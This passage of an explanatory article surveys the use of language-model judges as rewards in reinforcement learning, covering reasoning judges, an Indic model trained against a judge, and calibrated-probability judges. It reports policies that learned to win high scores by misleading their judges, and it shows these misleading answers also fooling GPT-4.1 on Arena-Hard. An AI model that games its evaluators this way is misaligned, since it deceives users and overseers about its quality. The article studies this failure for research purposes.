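Reasoning alone therefore wasn't enough, and the judges also needed to learn from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and to reason at sufficient length. When the original Qwen3-4B served as the reasoning judge without further training, the policies improved only slightly. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to less severe reward hacking than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the policies trained with it also got worse as training went on.

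A smaller experiment used two pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters each. The judge that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b's choices on 94.8% of pairs, and the one that didn't agreed on 90.0%. The reward for each of the policy's answers was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with pointwise judges. As before, training with the reasoning judge led to high scores from gpt-oss-120b, while training with the other judge led to reward hacking.

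### What "better" means when a model does the grading

The policies' answers cast doubt on the reasoning judges' success. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy had consistently learned to win high scores by misleading the judge instead of helping the user. The grading instructions already required very low scores for manipulative answers, and several stricter versions did not stop gpt-oss-120b from being misled.

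Such answers also misled a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The table gives the style-adjusted scores in per cent.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B, trained with the pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
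| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

GPT-4.1 rated an 8-billion-parameter model's misleading answers well above its own and almost as high as o3's. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored much lower on this benchmark, which the team attributes to the difference in starting models.

The reasoning judges trained policies that got higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but the final scores can't show whether those policies gave more useful answers. The team reports no human ratings of the policies at different stages, so it isn't clear whether the slow early rise reflected real improvement.

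The experiment may even favor judges that share the evaluator's weaknesses. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably makes some of the same mistakes, so a policy that exploits those mistakes gets high scores from both models. A policy trained with a different kind of judge exploits mistakes that gpt-oss-120b doesn't make, so gpt-oss-120b gives it a lower score. On this reading, the non-reasoning judges did not necessarily train worse policies, because the failures of their policies were just easier for gpt-oss-120b to detect.

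The transfer to GPT-4.1 complicates this explanation because it suggests that strong judges share some weaknesses. A more careful judge may catch the crude ways of winning a high score but miss the ones that other strong judges also miss. It would then be a better judge by most tests, but the remaining exploitation would be harder to notice. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on misleading answers, updating their prompts and rubrics, and combining several judges. But judges with the same weakness would still agree on the wrong score, so some of the evaluation needs to come from people or from tasks with checkable results.

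### Training an Indic model against a judge

Developers already use judges as rewards for large models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes three earlier cases. For DeepSeek-V4, a rubric-guided judge replaced scalar reward models, and the policy itself serves as the judge. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 compares its own answers in pairs. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament.

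Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) at the Indian company Gnani.AI give an unusually frank account of what such training does in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They trained a judge and used it on an unreleased experimental version of the company's 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages.

The judge starts from Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. It reads two answers, scores the helpfulness of each, and ranks them without allowing a tie. During GRPO training, it earns 4 points for the right ranking, minus penalties for scores that differ from the labels or contradict the ranking. It loses 8 points for an unreadable verdict. In 78% of groups, all the judgments favoured the same answer, so only the penalties provided a training signal. The team did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, because that would have turned tiny differences between scores into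 large updates.

The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. But the preference labels for the Indian languages came from Gemini Flash, and Raj and colleagues have not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak those languages. The judge's score on a subset of JudgeBench also fell from 88.3% to 83.7% when its judgments were limited to 4,096 tokens, because some ended before the verdict. A limit like this would also leave some verdicts missing when the judge is used to provide rewards.

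For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which the team arranges in a ring. The judge compares each answer only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Every answer appears once in each position, so a preference for one position cancels out. But a middling answer does badly if both its neighbours happen to be strong.

After 20 steps, the policy's results had changed as follows:

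| Benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +13.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +8.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | +5.8 |
| Indic instruction-following | +4.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| Finding an answer in a given text | −24 to −38 |
| Translation to and from Indian languages | −17 |

Empty and unfinished outputs also became rarer on most of the benchmarks where the team checked, which may account for some of the gains.

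The lower score on finding answers comes largely from how the answers are phrased. The earlier version copied the few words that answered the question, while the version trained with the judge put them in a full sentence. If the expected answer has 3 words and the policy gives those 3 plus 12 others, recall is still perfect but precision is 3/15, so F1 drops from 100 to 33. A user might well prefer the full sentence, but it is less suitable for a program that needs only the answer.

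The translation loss is more serious. On tasks that required English output, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the source text instead of translating it. The judge's benchmark scores gave no indication of this problem.

### Reasoning that the judge cannot see

The policy reasons before it answers, but Raj and colleagues showed the judge only the answer. The length of the reasoning therefore affected the judge's score only through its effect on the answer, and it drifted during training. The team tried three ways to control it:

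1. A bonus for the shortest reasoning in a group drove the average length from 6,020 characters to zero. The judge's scores kept improving.
2. A target length with penalties on both sides still shortened the reasoning by 60%, and the model lost more than 25 points on AIME.
3. A penalty only above a generous limit kept the judge's scores up without pulling the reasoning towards a particular length. The team adopted this one.

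The first result shows that the judge's score reveals little about the policy's reasoning, since the policy could evidently write high-scoring answers without reasoning. The AIME result shows that some problems still require reasoning, and a judge that mainly scores answers to other kinds of prompts would not detect the loss of it.

The team also tried to protect skills with checkable answers by having programs grade 30% of the prompts. But between 35% and 49% of the checkable groups contained only right or only wrong answers, so training discarded them. It discarded none of the judge's groups, because the judge must always pick a winner, even between equally good answers. The checkable prompts therefore had about 20% of the influence on training instead of 30%, and the team stopped the run after 30 steps.

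The team got better results by training the damaged model to match the token probabilities of its earlier version, using only mathematics and multiple-choice prompts. This recovered 81% of the losses on six benchmarks. The model kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three-quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but its instruction-following in English fell by 2.6 points. The method recovered 84% of the loss in finding answers, while averaging the weights of the two versions recovered 41%.

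### Does a reward need calibrated confidence?

Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, argue that a reward mainly needs trustworthy probabilities, and that a judge doesn't have to write long critiques to provide them. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are in fact right. Their judge has 26 billion parameters and writes nothing. It reads a problem and an answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. It does this with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the average $p$ then goes through a correction with two fitted numbers:

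$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),\qquad a=1.036,\quad b=-0.556$$

This lowers a probability of 0.80 to 0.71 and one of 0.50 to 0.36. According to the paper's summary, about a hundred labels are enough for the correction, but the judge used in training had 1,024.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on mathematics problems and varied only the reward. The "ordinary" judge in the table is the model they built their own judge from, and it gives its probability through the usual next-token output.

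| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Known answers | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the known answers, which the judge did not see. The random reward is a control, because some Qwen models improve even when trained with meaningless rewards. Here it made no clear difference, so the gain must come from the judge.

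The result is less clear for the comparison that matters most to the argument. The policy trained with the calibrated judge is 1.3 points ahead of the one trained with the ordinary judge, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +3.1. Both judges had received the same two-number correction, so this wasn't a test of calibration against no calibration. On the policy's own answers, the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one, but this improvement in calibration had no clear effect on the policy.

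GRPO's use of group averages may explain this, because an error that shifts all the scores in a group equally cancels out. Training depends on how well the judge separates right from wrong answers within a group, and 57% of the groups contained only right or only wrong answers. Calibration can still help in those groups. If a judge gives eight wrong answers probabilities close to zero, the differences between them are tiny and barely affect the policy, as long as training doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out that division.

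The judge's calibration also depends on the kind of problem. When training used only problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The policy reached 74.1%, and training with the known answers reached 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On programming tasks, only 74% of the answers that the judge rated above 0.9 before the correction were right.

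The run showed no sign of reward hacking, and the calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But the run lasted 100 steps, while the sharp rise that Liu and colleagues traced to misleading answers came after 700 or more. Math problems also have answers to check against, unlike most chat requests.

The larger claim about critiques remains untested, because Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy with a judge that writes critiques or with a scalar reward model. They also ran each setting only once, with a judge they developed themselves that was about 15 times the size of the policy. Their argument about compute is stronger, since scoring 256 answers took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step, and they estimate that sampling 8 to 32 critiques per answer would require 10 to 100 times more decoding.

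### Choosing among finished answers

A judge can also improve results without training the policy, by picking the best of several answers. In the groups where exactly one of eight answers was right, Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge and 12.5% for a random choice. But Fan and colleagues' test with eight solutions showed that a better judge doesn't always select better answers.

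Selection is less exposed to exploitation because the policy never learns from the judge's mistakes. If one answer in a thousand fools the judge, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain such an answer. But the risk grows with the number of answers. With a thousand answers per prompt, 63% of groups would contain at least one such answer, and the judge would pick it.
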